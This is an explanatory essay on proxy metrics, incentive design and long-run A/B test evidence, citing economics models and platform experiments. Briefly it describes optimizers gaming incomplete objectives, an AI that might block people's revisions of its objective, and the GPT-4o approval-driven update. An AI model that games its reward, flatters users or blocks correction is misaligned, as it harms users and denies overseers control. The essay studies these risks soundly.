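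The fixed fee works for the contractor because a person will do some useful work without a bonus and can follow instructions about how to divide it, but a training algorithm learns nothing without an objective, so designers cannot take the reward away. Two other remedies from the multitask model transfer more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer who cannot reward a task can still restrict the activities that compete with it, for example by forbidding personal business during working hours. In the notification example, the service could cap the number of notifications per user. They also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, then use stronger incentives in the first. For instance, one product team might be judged on page speed, while a separate team with looser targets handles content quality.

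A principal can also choose the agent. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study companies that want both profit, which they can measure well, and social impact, which they measure badly. They show that the best manager can be one who cares more about impact than the investors do. The company can then reward profit strongly without drawing too much effort away from impact.

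### Baker's model of distortion

It might seem that a measure is safe to reward if it has correlated closely with the outcome. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, instead describes a measure by its distortion and its risk. In the simple version that Gibbons presents, an agent chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂. The true value y and the measure p both depend on them:

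y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + noise

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The principal pays a salary plus b for each unit of p, and the actions cost the agent ½(a₁² + a₂²). How well this contract works depends on whether the actions that raise p also raise y, which depends on the angle between the weight vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂).

Suppose a₁ is effort spent on article quality and a₂ is effort spent on clickbait. A unit of a₁ adds 1 to long-run value and a unit of a₂ subtracts 0.5, so f = (1, −0.5). A unit of either adds one click, so g = (1, 1). An agent paid b per click increases each action until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, which happens at a₁ = a₂ = b. Long-run value is then b − 0.5b = 0.5b, and the effort costs ½(b² + b²) = b².

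| Reward per click (b) | Clicks | Long-run value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best reward is 0.25 per click. A reward of 1 would be right if clicks were the true value, but here it quadruples every metric on the dashboard and produces a net loss of 0.5.

If the principal could reward long-run value directly, the agent would choose a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −0.5, where the negative a₂ means working to remove clickbait. That would give a value of 1.25 at a cost of 0.625, for a net value of 0.625. The best reward based on clicks achieves a tenth of that net value.

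The same calculation works for any weights. The net value of a reward of strength b is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g| is the length of g. It is largest at b = (f·g)/|g|², where it equals ½(f·g)²/|g|². The most that any reward could achieve is ½|f|². Dividing one by the other gives

share of attainable surplus = (f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. In the example, that is 0.25/(1.25 × 2) = 0.1, and the angle is about 72 degrees.

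Now suppose that all of last year's changes varied the quality of articles but not the amount of clickbait. Every change that raised clicks by one unit also raised long-run value by one unit. Without noise, the correlation is exactly 1, and an analyst could reasonably call clicks a perfect measure. Under a reward of 1 per click, the agent adds two units of clicks. An analyst using the old relationship would predict a gain of two units of long-run value, but the true gain is half a unit, before subtracting the cost of effort.

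If last year's changes had varied quality and clickbait independently and by similar amounts, the correlation would have been 0.32, the cosine of the angle. Past correlations are therefore informative to the extent that past changes included the actions the reward will encourage. Shared noise can also make a correlation misleading. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price may be closely correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager can raise this year's earnings by neglecting long-run investments that the stock price reflects.

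In the table, long-run value still rises with clicks, and the loss comes from wasted effort. The reward does more harm when clickbait takes less effort to make. Suppose each level of clickbait takes a quarter as much effort as before. The agent then chooses four units of clickbait for every unit of quality, and long-run value changes by b − 0.5 × 4b = −b. Any positive reward for clicks now lowers long-run value, even before subtracting the agent's effort.

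The model also applies to a small step in training a program. A common method changes each of the program's parameters in proportion to its effect on the objective, just as the agent sets each action to b times its effect on p. The step size corresponds to b. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small enough step raises the true value, but part of every step goes in a harmful direction.

Designers can often gain more by correcting the measure than by adjusting the strength of the reward. Suppose the service can also count readers who leave an article within seconds, and that each unit of clickbait adds one of these early exits while quality has no effect on them. Clicks minus early exits has weights (1, 0) on quality and clickbait, which raises the attainable share from 10% to 80%. Subtracting 1.5 times early exits instead gives the true weights, (1, −0.5), and raises the share to 100%.

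Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise. This holds in the model because its agents are indifferent to risk and so do not mind a noisy bonus. In an A/B test, a well-aligned measure can still be nearly useless if it is too noisy, as Bing found with sessions per user.

### Objectives that leave something out

Baker's principal can reward too strongly, but the increasing difficulty of additional effort for the agent limits the harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a system optimizes an incomplete objective for as long as it can. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the designer can include only some of them in the system's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

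Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure.

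Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The objective is 2 and true value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the attributes in its objective, true value rises until all four attributes are at 5, where true value is 20 and the objective is 10. The system can still increase the objective, so it continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The objective is then at its maximum of 14.1, but true value has also fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

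The omitted attributes end at their minimum because, if one were above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it and use the resources to raise its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any objective that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes, provided the system settles at a final state.

Gains in the other attributes might still outweigh the complete loss of the omitted ones, so their main theorem adds a condition. It assumes that true value and resource use are continuous and rise with every attribute, and it requires that, for any level of value u, the feasible states with value at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has value below u. Then, however low u is, fully optimizing any incomplete objective brings true value down to u or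 below, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, some incomplete objective can avoid this result. Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the condition, since each further unit of an attribute then adds less value for the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each revision, people choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At the recommender's starting point, a small increase in revenue adds seven times as much value for the same resources as a small increase in well-being, so revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to include. When all four reach 5, they are equally valuable and the designers should stop. They prove that repeated revisions of this kind give steady improvement under these conditions:

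- True value and the resource limit are smooth and have non-increasing returns.
- The system moves slowly compared with the time between revisions and does not prevent people from making them.
- The system wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to raise one in its objective.

If the system can waste resources, no objective is safe in the worst case, and the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the system off immediately. If the system can instead hold constant every attribute that its objective omits, people can include the most and least valuable attributes in the objective at each revision. The system then moves resources from the least valuable attribute to the most valuable, and the process converges on the best possible state.

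Revising the objective requires people to know how valuable the omitted attributes currently are, including those they left out because they could not measure them. Revising a recommender's objective every month does not help if nobody has learned anything new about the community's well-being that month. If a service retrains its model weekly and the harm takes a year to appear, it will retrain the model about 50 times before anyone has a reason to change the objective.

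### How much optimization a measure can bear

The theorem describes a limit that most products never reach. In the recommender example, the objective can rise from 2 to 14 before true value falls below its starting level. The service would do better to stop at 10, but going somewhat past that still leaves it better off than when it started. A product that starts closer to the right balance can raise the objective much less before it loses value overall. If revenue and engagement quality start at 4 each and the other two at 5.8, true value starts at 19.7 and falls below that once the objective passes 11.7. Optimizing a measure that helped improve a new product may therefore harm a mature one.

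Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak to predict actual harm, because the theorem requires an omitted attribute to be able to fall far enough. In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither happiness nor beauty can go below zero, and the objective includes only happiness. Full optimization ends with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty. That is a loss if both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it rules out any measure of true value with a lowest possible level, and overoptimization can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

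Experience on platforms fits the view that moderate optimization is often safe. Sigerson and colleagues report that most workshop participants did not consider sign reversals, where a change's short-run and long-run effects point in opposite directions, a common problem. Participants saw more reversals in changes to signals of content quality, in aggressive attempts to make money from games, and in some pricing tests. In the first two cases, a product can gain now by giving up something the short-run measure omits.

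An A/B test usually puts only mild pressure on a measure, because a team chooses between a few designs that people proposed for other reasons. Training puts much more pressure on it, because the algorithm can adjust a very large number of settings at once. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2023 when they used reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) with a simplified model of the reward. A measure can therefore be good enough for deciding whether to release a model but a bad objective for training one. Users' approval may be such a measure, judging by OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

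A measure that includes every attribute can still cause problems if its weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a restaurant whose AI system optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. People want a balance of the two, but a system that weights meals too heavily could buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely.

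The loss from using the wrong weights depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose true value is 2a + b but the objective is a + 2b. If the constraint is a + b ≤ 1, the system puts everything into b and gets a true value of 1 out of a possible 2. If the constraint is a² + b² ≤ 1, so that pushing either one toward its maximum means giving up more and more of the other, the system produces a mixture and gets 80% of the maximum true value.

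Cross and colleagues prove a general version for a bounded set of possible states. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Some objective that values every attribute will drive true value down to η or lower if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less to people. The result doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an objective.

They also show why testing an objective on typical cases gives limited protection. In their railway example, a system controls two switches, so it has four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. Suppose an objective matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash a value of 1.0. A system that maximizes this objective will choose the crash every time.

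Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a system optimizes, such as quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by the measure and picks at random from the top share q. Suppose one action in 10,000 gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. A system that maximizes the measure always picks that action, while a quantilizer with q = 10% chooses among the top 1,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. The quantilizer's average score is lower, since it also passes over actions that score highest because they are good. It offers little protection when many high-scoring actions exploit the flaw. If half of the top tenth promote clickbait, the quantilizer will promote clickbait half the time.

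## What long-running experiments show

A company can learn how well early results predict later ones by leaving an experiment running for months or years. Few tests run that long, partly because engineers have to maintain two versions of the product throughout. Sigerson and colleagues counted at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. In the results companies have made public, some effects grow over time, others shrink, and a few change sign.

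### Google's experiments on learning to ignore advertisements

When a search engine puts more advertisements on a page, people immediately click on more of them. Over time, people also learn to ignore advertisements if the ones they see are useless, and to look at them if the ones they see are good. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call these learned responses ads blindness and ads sightedness, and describe how they measured them at Google.

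Running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not isolate the effect of learning. The immediate effect was often much larger, and it varied with the season and with other updates to the advertising system, so even a small shift in it could hide months of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they redesigned the experiment.

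For several months, one group saw version A and the other saw version B. The experimenters then showed both groups the same version, so any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had seen before. This "post-period" gave reliable and repeatable measurements, but only after the treatment had ended.

To track the learning as it happened, they added a second experiment. Each day they drew a new random set of users (strictly, browser cookies, the small files by which a website recognizes a returning visitor) and showed them version B for that day only. These users came from a large pool that saw the control, version A, on nearly all other days, so they arrived with habits formed on version A. The long-term group also saw version B that day, so the immediate effect was the same in both groups and cancelled out of the comparison.

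Suppose people randomly assigned to version B for one day click on 3% of its advertisements, while people who have seen version B for three months click on 2.85%. The learned effect is a 5% fall in willingness to click. If version B raised total clicks by 4% on its first day, then after three months total clicks are 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988 times their level without version B, a loss of 1.2%. A test lasting a few days would have shown a gain of nearly 4%.

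For ten different changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same rate each time. Let D be the immediate effect, L the learned effect once it is complete, and h the half-life, the time that half of the learning takes. For small effects, the total after t days is then about

effect(t) = D + L × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

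Workshop participants estimated that ranking changes take around a month to produce half of their full effect on a social network's daily active users. At that rate, 28% of the full effect has appeared by day 14. Because a test's result usually averages over all of its days, a two-week test measures only about 15% of the full effect.

If a change has an immediate effect of +1% and an eventual learned effect of −1.25%, its total effect is still +0.65% after two weeks, reaches zero only around day 70, and then settles at −0.25%. With a learned effect of −2%, the total would reach zero on day 30. For a given immediate gain, the smaller the eventual loss, the longer the reversal takes to appear.

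In a conference paper on these experiments, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the same researchers traced blindness and sightedness to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked. They judged quality by relevance and by the pages the advertisements led to. Google can measure both in a short test, so the researchers built a model that predicts the learned effect from these measurements and used the model in an overall evaluation criterion.

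The model had little training data because each observation was a whole study, usually with about three months of treatment. Several studies tested similar changes, and Hohnhold and colleagues warn that a model can look more accurate than it is if near-copies of the same change appear in both the training data and the data used to check it. Their model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the advertising system, but they found changes to page design much harder to model.

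*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists unstable cookies among the problems that can distort the results of long experiments. Someone who clears cookies looks like a new user, and people whose cookies last for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that there is no reason for such a bias to vary with the quality of the advertisements, as their measurements do. This is good evidence that the learning is real, but the estimate of its size could still be too low, because some people recorded in one group will have spent part of the time in another.

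In 2011 Google acted on the results by changing the function that ranks advertisements in its auction so that it gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, because the learned effects there were strong. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, the cut was good for both users and the business.

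### Pandora's 21-month experiment

The music service Pandora ran an advertising experiment for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016, with nearly 35 million listeners. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*.

Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour. It played one advertisement per break, two per break, or alternated between one and two. Each of the nine combinations went to a random 1% of listeners. Another 10% formed a control group, which kept the usual schedule of four breaks an hour and an average of 1.5 advertisements per break. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout. The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 advertisements an hour, but the groups' actual averages ranged only from 2.7 to 5.0, partly because Pandora often had no suitable advertisement for a slot and partly because it changed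 the schedules only in its mobile app.

In the final month, the group with the most advertisements listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. On average, each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.1%.

A 1% increase in advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and by 0.07% at the end. The gap between the groups kept widening for a year and mostly stabilized after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. Sigerson and colleagues say more cautiously that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Pandora phased in the new schedules over six weeks, but this should account for little of the growth in the effect, because the estimates are based on the advertisements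 people actually heard.

Listeners mostly responded by using Pandora less often. Goli and colleagues attribute about 18% of the lost hours to people listening for less time on the days they used the service, 42% to people using it on fewer days, and 40% to people who did not listen at all that month. A team that used listening time per active day as its early measure would have missed more than four fifths of the loss.

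Averages over the people who remain can move in the wrong direction. Suppose 50 people listen to a service for one hour a week and 50 listen for three, an average of two hours. If extra advertisements drive away ten of the light listeners, the average rises to 2.1 hours, although total listening falls from 200 hours to 190. Dmitriev and colleagues include this problem, survivorship bias, among their pitfalls.

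How long a test needs to run also depends on the outcome being measured. A later Pandora experiment varied the number of advertisements for more than seven million users over 18 months. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, found that the effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

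### What Pandora's past data would have shown

Goli and colleagues used the 21-month results to check methods that don't require an experiment. The 18 million listeners in the control group heard different numbers of advertisements for ordinary commercial reasons, and the researchers used those differences to estimate the effect of advertising on listening.

| Method | Estimated effect of one more advertisement per hour on hours listened |
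|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for different ages and cities | −11.5% |

All three comparisons exaggerated the harm, and the more elaborate methods did worse. One likely reason is that Pandora limits how often a person hears the same advertisement, so someone who listens all day uses up the available advertisements and then hears fewer per hour. Heavy listening therefore lowers the rate of advertising, which is easy to mistake for evidence that less advertising makes people listen more.

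The past data gave the wrong sign for the effect of advertisements on subscriptions. In the experiment, each extra advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners who paid for the version without advertisements by 0.14 percentage points. In the control group's data, each extra advertisement per hour was associated with a share 0.10 points lower, or 0.15 points lower after adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening. An analyst could easily have explained the negative association, since people annoyed by advertisements might use the service less and see less point in paying for it.

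Goli and colleagues did not test a surrogate index, which would rely on the link between early and later listening rather than on the effect of advertising. Workshop participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could fully remove confounding from such a link.

### Effects that changed sign

Bing's buggy search results raised queries and revenue, but that test did not show whether users would eventually leave. In another experiment, Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. As Sigerson and colleagues recount, Song and colleagues reported in 2013 that people put more effort into refining their queries, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

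Facebook and YouTube have had reversals too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of an earlier industry workshop, describes two of them. In one, Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer terms for content quality. Removing the terms aimed at clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) made the biggest difference.

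| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bing makes its search results less relevant | More effort on refining queries | Fewer return visits |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes content-quality terms from its ranking | About 0.4% more items shown after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
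| YouTube demotes "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than in the holdout after three months |

A team that judged these changes by short tests of activity could have mistakenly launched the first and third and rejected the other two. The notification filter removes some visits at once because it sends fewer notifications. This loss can turn into a gain if the remaining notifications are worth opening, because over time people may pay more attention to them and be less likely to turn them off.

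The evidence for the Facebook and YouTube ranking cases is weaker than the evidence for Pandora. Facebook's one-month figure comes from an internal document, and its two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of either later effect. Facebook presumably changed other parts of its ranking over those two years, so the later result may partly reflect how the missing terms would have worked with newer features.

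An effect can reverse because of timing alone, even if users learn nothing. If a discount only persuades travellers to book in March instead of May, bookings rise in the first weeks and fall later. Sigerson and colleagues list such pull-forward effects among the reasons results change over time. They also report that at Airbnb, where tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months, a bias related to lead days (the time between booking and stay) can give short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

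### Effects that shrank but kept their sign

Pinterest ran an experiment for more than a year on badges, the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. Badges raised the number of daily active users by 7% soon after the start. The effect later shrank to 2.5% but stayed positive, so an early decision to launch them would still have been correct. However, the early result could have misled Pinterest about which features to prioritize, because a feature with a steady gain of 4% would have looked much worse than badges in a short test and turned out better.

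Such a decline can come from a novelty effect, in which people try something because it is new and then lose interest. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper from Microsoft, describes a test that changed the mail button on msn.com. The button got extra clicks at first, but these faded as users learned what had changed. Some people may also have clicked the button next to it to check whether the other buttons still worked. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying its users. The early clicks were a sign of confusion, and a team that counted them as engagement would have wrongly called the change a success.

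People can also take time to discover or get used to an improvement, in which case the early effect is smaller than the long-run effect. This is called a primacy effect. YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for over four months, and the increase in people who watched at least one video a day grew over time.

Most workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common, but they disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data from its tests. This helps if the novelty wears off within a week, but not if an effect builds for a year, as Pandora's did.

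### Netflix's comparison of 200 tests

To estimate how often short tests mislead, analysts need many experiments with both early and late results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether forecasts from the first 14 days of a test led to the same decisions as effects measured over 63 days. It uses 200 tests of personalization algorithms at Netflix. The tests had 1,098 arms in total, each a changed version that Netflix compared with a control group.

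The study used an autosurrogate, which predicts a long-run outcome from early readings of that outcome alone. The outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour, averaged over 63 days. A linear regression predicted this average from the member's values on each of the first 14 days. The regression was fitted to either the same members' data from before the test or data from a similar test.

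A change counted as a winner, fit to launch, if its effect was positive and statistically significant. The forecasts and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes forecast to be winners, 79% were winners at 63 days (precision). Of the 63-day winners, 65% had been forecast to be winners (recall). No change forecast to be a winner had a significant negative effect at 63 days.

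High agreement is easy to achieve here because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched that share of the results without using any data.

High agreement is even easier to reach for launch decisions. If 100 of 1,000 arms are winners at 63 days, the reported precision and recall imply that a team using the forecasts would launch 65 winners and 17 other arms, and miss 35 winners. Its decisions would differ from those based on the 63-day results for 17 + 35 = 52 arms and match for the other 94.8%. A team that never launched anything would reach 90% agreement and find no winners.

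The 95% figure probably describes launch decisions, although Zhang and colleagues also use it for agreement on statistical conclusions. About 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, compared with 79% of the 63-day results. At least 7.5% of arms must therefore have had a significant 63-day effect but no significant forecast, so agreement on statistical conclusions was at most about 92.5%.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the forecasts reached significance less often than the direct results, even though the forecasts had less variance. A likely explanation is that the regression scales down early behaviour, because a member who watches an unusual amount for two weeks tends to return to normal. If this scaling multiplies both the estimated effect and its standard error by 0.7, the standard error is smaller, but the ratio between them, which determines significance, stays the same.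 The average difference between the forecasts and the direct results was close to zero, but that does not rule out this scaling, since underestimated gains and underestimated losses would cancel out.

The comparison was also a fairly easy test of the forecasts. The 14 days of data they used make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the forecasts and the average share some chance variation, which tends to raise agreement. And 63 days is short compared with the year that Pandora's listeners took to respond. If learning has a half-life of a month, a 63-day average includes a little under half of the learned effect.

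### Whether extra tests make up for missed winners

Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing is probably worth the missed winners. If two-week tests find 65% of the winners, a team needs 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as many tests to find the same number (they report about 53% more). They estimate that moving from two-month to two-week tests could free enough capacity to run up to 300% more tests.

This arithmetic counts winners, but a company cares about their total value. Suppose each winner that the forecasts find is worth 1. If each missed winner is worth only 0.5, because small effects are easier to miss, then 100 winners are worth 65 + 17.5 = 82.5. The forecasts capture 65 of that, so the team needs only 27% more tests to make up the difference. If each missed winner is worth 2, because its benefits build up slowly, the total is 135 and the team needs 108% more tests.

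The calculation also assumes that the extra ideas are as good as those the team would have tested anyway. If they yield only half as much per test, the requirement again rises to 108%. The calculation also ignores the drawbacks of launches that were not winners at 63 days, though each adds code to maintain and some may do slight harm. On the other hand, some of the missed winners were probably not real improvements, because chance alone makes some 63-day results significant.

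Even 108% is well below 300%, so the case for shorter tests holds under fairly pessimistic numbers if the team has enough ideas to test. But it assumes that the 63-day results are a good guide to later ones. Both kinds of test will miss harm that appears only after six months, and a team that runs more tests will launch more changes that cause such harm.

### How rare reversals are

The workshop participants' view that reversals are rare has some support beyond Netflix. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who, in 2012, could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. They also cite Google's finding that a short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect. Participants thought the public literature overstates the problem because reversals are more interesting to write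 about.

Participants also broadly agreed that it is often hard to beat the simplest autosurrogate, the short-run effect on the long-run measure itself. It is easy to understand, whereas managers lose trust in a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved. But participants mostly judged such measures by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. At Pandora, the early effect of advertisements on listening hours had the right sign but was only about a third of the long-run effect. That would show that listeners dislike advertisements, but a company using it to choose how many to play would have badly underestimated the loss in listening.

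The simple approach also has known limitations. A two-week test cannot directly measure how many people are active in a month. Travellers book too rarely for early bookings to be informative, so a travel site needs other signs of intent. Early revenue can mislead when a change raises it at the expense of engagement. Participants also expected autosurrogates to do worse for new products and radical redesigns.

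Most of the workshop's experts worked for platforms, and much of what they know comes from experiments that outsiders can't examine. They may also be inclined to favor the short tests their companies depend on. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

A harder problem is that companies do not choose at random which tests to keep running. Teams usually end a routine test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important launches. Tests of obviously bad changes are especially likely to end early, so there is less evidence about whether early losses last.

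Short tests can hide reversals. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell in the first weeks, and a team that went by watch time alone would have dropped the change. YouTube saw the later gain only because it kept the change. When a change looks good at first but does harm later, a company will find out only if it keeps a holdout after the launch. Short tests can also leave out people who rarely use a service, and they may respond differently from heavy users.

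The Microsoft researchers' standard was also demanding, because it required two significant results in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the effect was +0.65% after two weeks but ended at −0.25%. With the same amount of noise, detecting the later loss would take almost seven times as many users as detecting the early gain, so a search for significant reversals would miss most cases like this one.

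The public record suggests that large reversals are uncommon among the changes platforms normally test, but it does not give a reliable rate. Even a low rate can matter for a large platform. If it launches 1,000 changes a year and the effects of 1% of them later reverse, it adds ten harmful changes every year. The rate may be higher in teams that have a target for an early measure.

Workshop participants agreed that even a few long experiments are often worth running, because a platform can use them to check an early measure it already has. Learning the weights of a new index from experiments alone takes many more long experiments, at least one for each early measure in the index. Many organizations have too few relevant ones.

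## Choosing measures from archives of past experiments

A platform that has run thousands of A/B tests can use the results to work out which early measures to trust. Analysts treat each past test as one data point. Across tests, they compare the estimated effect on a short-run measure, such as clicks, with the estimated effect on the north-star metric, the measure the organization most wants to improve. If tests that raised clicks by 1% have usually raised retention by 0.2%, a new test that raises clicks by 1% will probably raise retention by about 0.2%.

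Comparing tests avoids most of the confounding in comparing users, because random assignment puts about the same mix of people in each test's two groups. Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants generally preferred measures learned from experiments, partly for this reason. But the two groups never match exactly, and the remaining difference matters when the effects of product changes are small.

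### Noise that two measures share

Suppose a platform runs 100 placebo tests, in which both groups see the same product, so every true effect is zero. In each test, chance puts slightly more heavy users in one group, and that group has both more clicks and better retention. The estimated effects on the two measures therefore rise and fall together. If clicks and retention have a correlation of 0.4 across users, their estimated effects will have a correlation of about 0.4 across the tests. Larger groups shrink the estimated effects but don't change this correlation. Running more tests measures it more precisely, but it still doesn't show whether product changes that raise clicks also raise retention.

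Real tests mix this noise with true effects. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe the mixture using covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Let Λ be the covariances of the true effects across tests, Ω the covariances of the measures across users, and n the number of users in each group. On average,

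covariance of estimated effects = Λ + 2Ω/n

The noise can even reverse the apparent relationship between two measures. Suppose that past tests mostly varied the amount of clickbait, so changes that raised clicks tended to lower retention. But users who click more also tend to stay. The figures below are scaled so that the true effects on each measure have a variance of 1. The slope is the covariance of the effects on the two measures divided by the variance of the effects on clicks. An analyst would read it as the change in retention that goes with one more unit of clicks.

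| | Variance of effects on clicks | Covariance with effects on retention | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Noise | 4 | 2 | |
| Estimated effects | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Estimated effects with ten times the users | 1.4 | −0.3 | −0.21 |

An analyst who fits a line to the estimated effects would conclude that clickbait improves retention. With ten times as many users per test, the slope has the right sign but is still less than half its true size. Even if the two measures shared no noise, noise in the clicks would flatten the slope, and the first estimate would be −0.5/5 = −0.1.

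Netflix has this problem even in tests that are large by most companies' standards. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues plotted the effects on a short-term and a long-term metric for 96 comparisons between a changed version and a control. The slope was about 50% larger when they kept only a million users from each test than when they kept 15 million.

### Removing the noise

A platform has data on all its users, so it can estimate Ω precisely and then subtract 2Ω/n from the covariance of the estimated effects. In the clickbait example, this gives a covariance of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and a variance of 5 − 4 = 1, which recovers the true slope. When the Netflix researchers applied this correction to smaller samples from their tests, it removed about 63% of the bias in the estimated covariance. The true covariance is unknown, so they measured bias against the corrected estimate from the full tests. The comparison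 is good evidence that the correction makes small tests agree with large ones, but it could not detect an error that affects both. The correction assumes that users vary in much the same way in every test.

Sample splitting removes the noise without an estimate of Ω. The analyst randomly divides the users of each test into two halves, then compares the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. A chance surplus of heavy users in one half has no bearing on the other half, because the halves contain different people. Let S₁ and S₂ be the estimated effects on clicks in the two halves, and Y₂ the estimated effect on retention in the second. If all effects are measured from their averages, then

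slope = sum of S₁ × Y₂ / sum of S₁ × S₂

where both sums run over all tests. The denominator also uses both halves, because squaring a single estimate would count its noise as a real effect. In the placebo tests, both sums would be close to zero, which correctly leaves the slope undetermined.

This is a version of the instrumental-variable method from economics. An instrument is something that changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Random assignment in a past test can serve as an instrument for clicks if the test affected retention only by changing clicks, because any shift in retention must then be due to the clicks. The standard way to use instruments, two-stage least squares, here means fitting a line through the tests' averages. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*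 that shared noise therefore biases this method, however many tests the archive contains, unless the tests get larger. To correct the bias, they split the users of each test into a few groups. The platform then needs to store only each group's averages, not every user's history. Meta has also published work on instrumental variables, in a 2026 case study by Day and colleagues.

Many changes affect retention other than through clicks. Faster pages, for example, may keep people coming back even if they click no more than before. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues show that the slope still measures the causal effect of an extra click on retention if, across tests, these other effects are unrelated to the effects on clicks. Even then, a forecast based on the slope covers only the part of a change's effect that goes through clicks.

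Clickbait violates this condition, because the changes that add the most clicks also annoy people most. The slope then combines the value of a click with the effect of the annoyance that usually accompanies it. It can still forecast new tests well if they have the same mixture of clicks and annoyance, but it would be wrong for a change that adds clicks without the annoyance.

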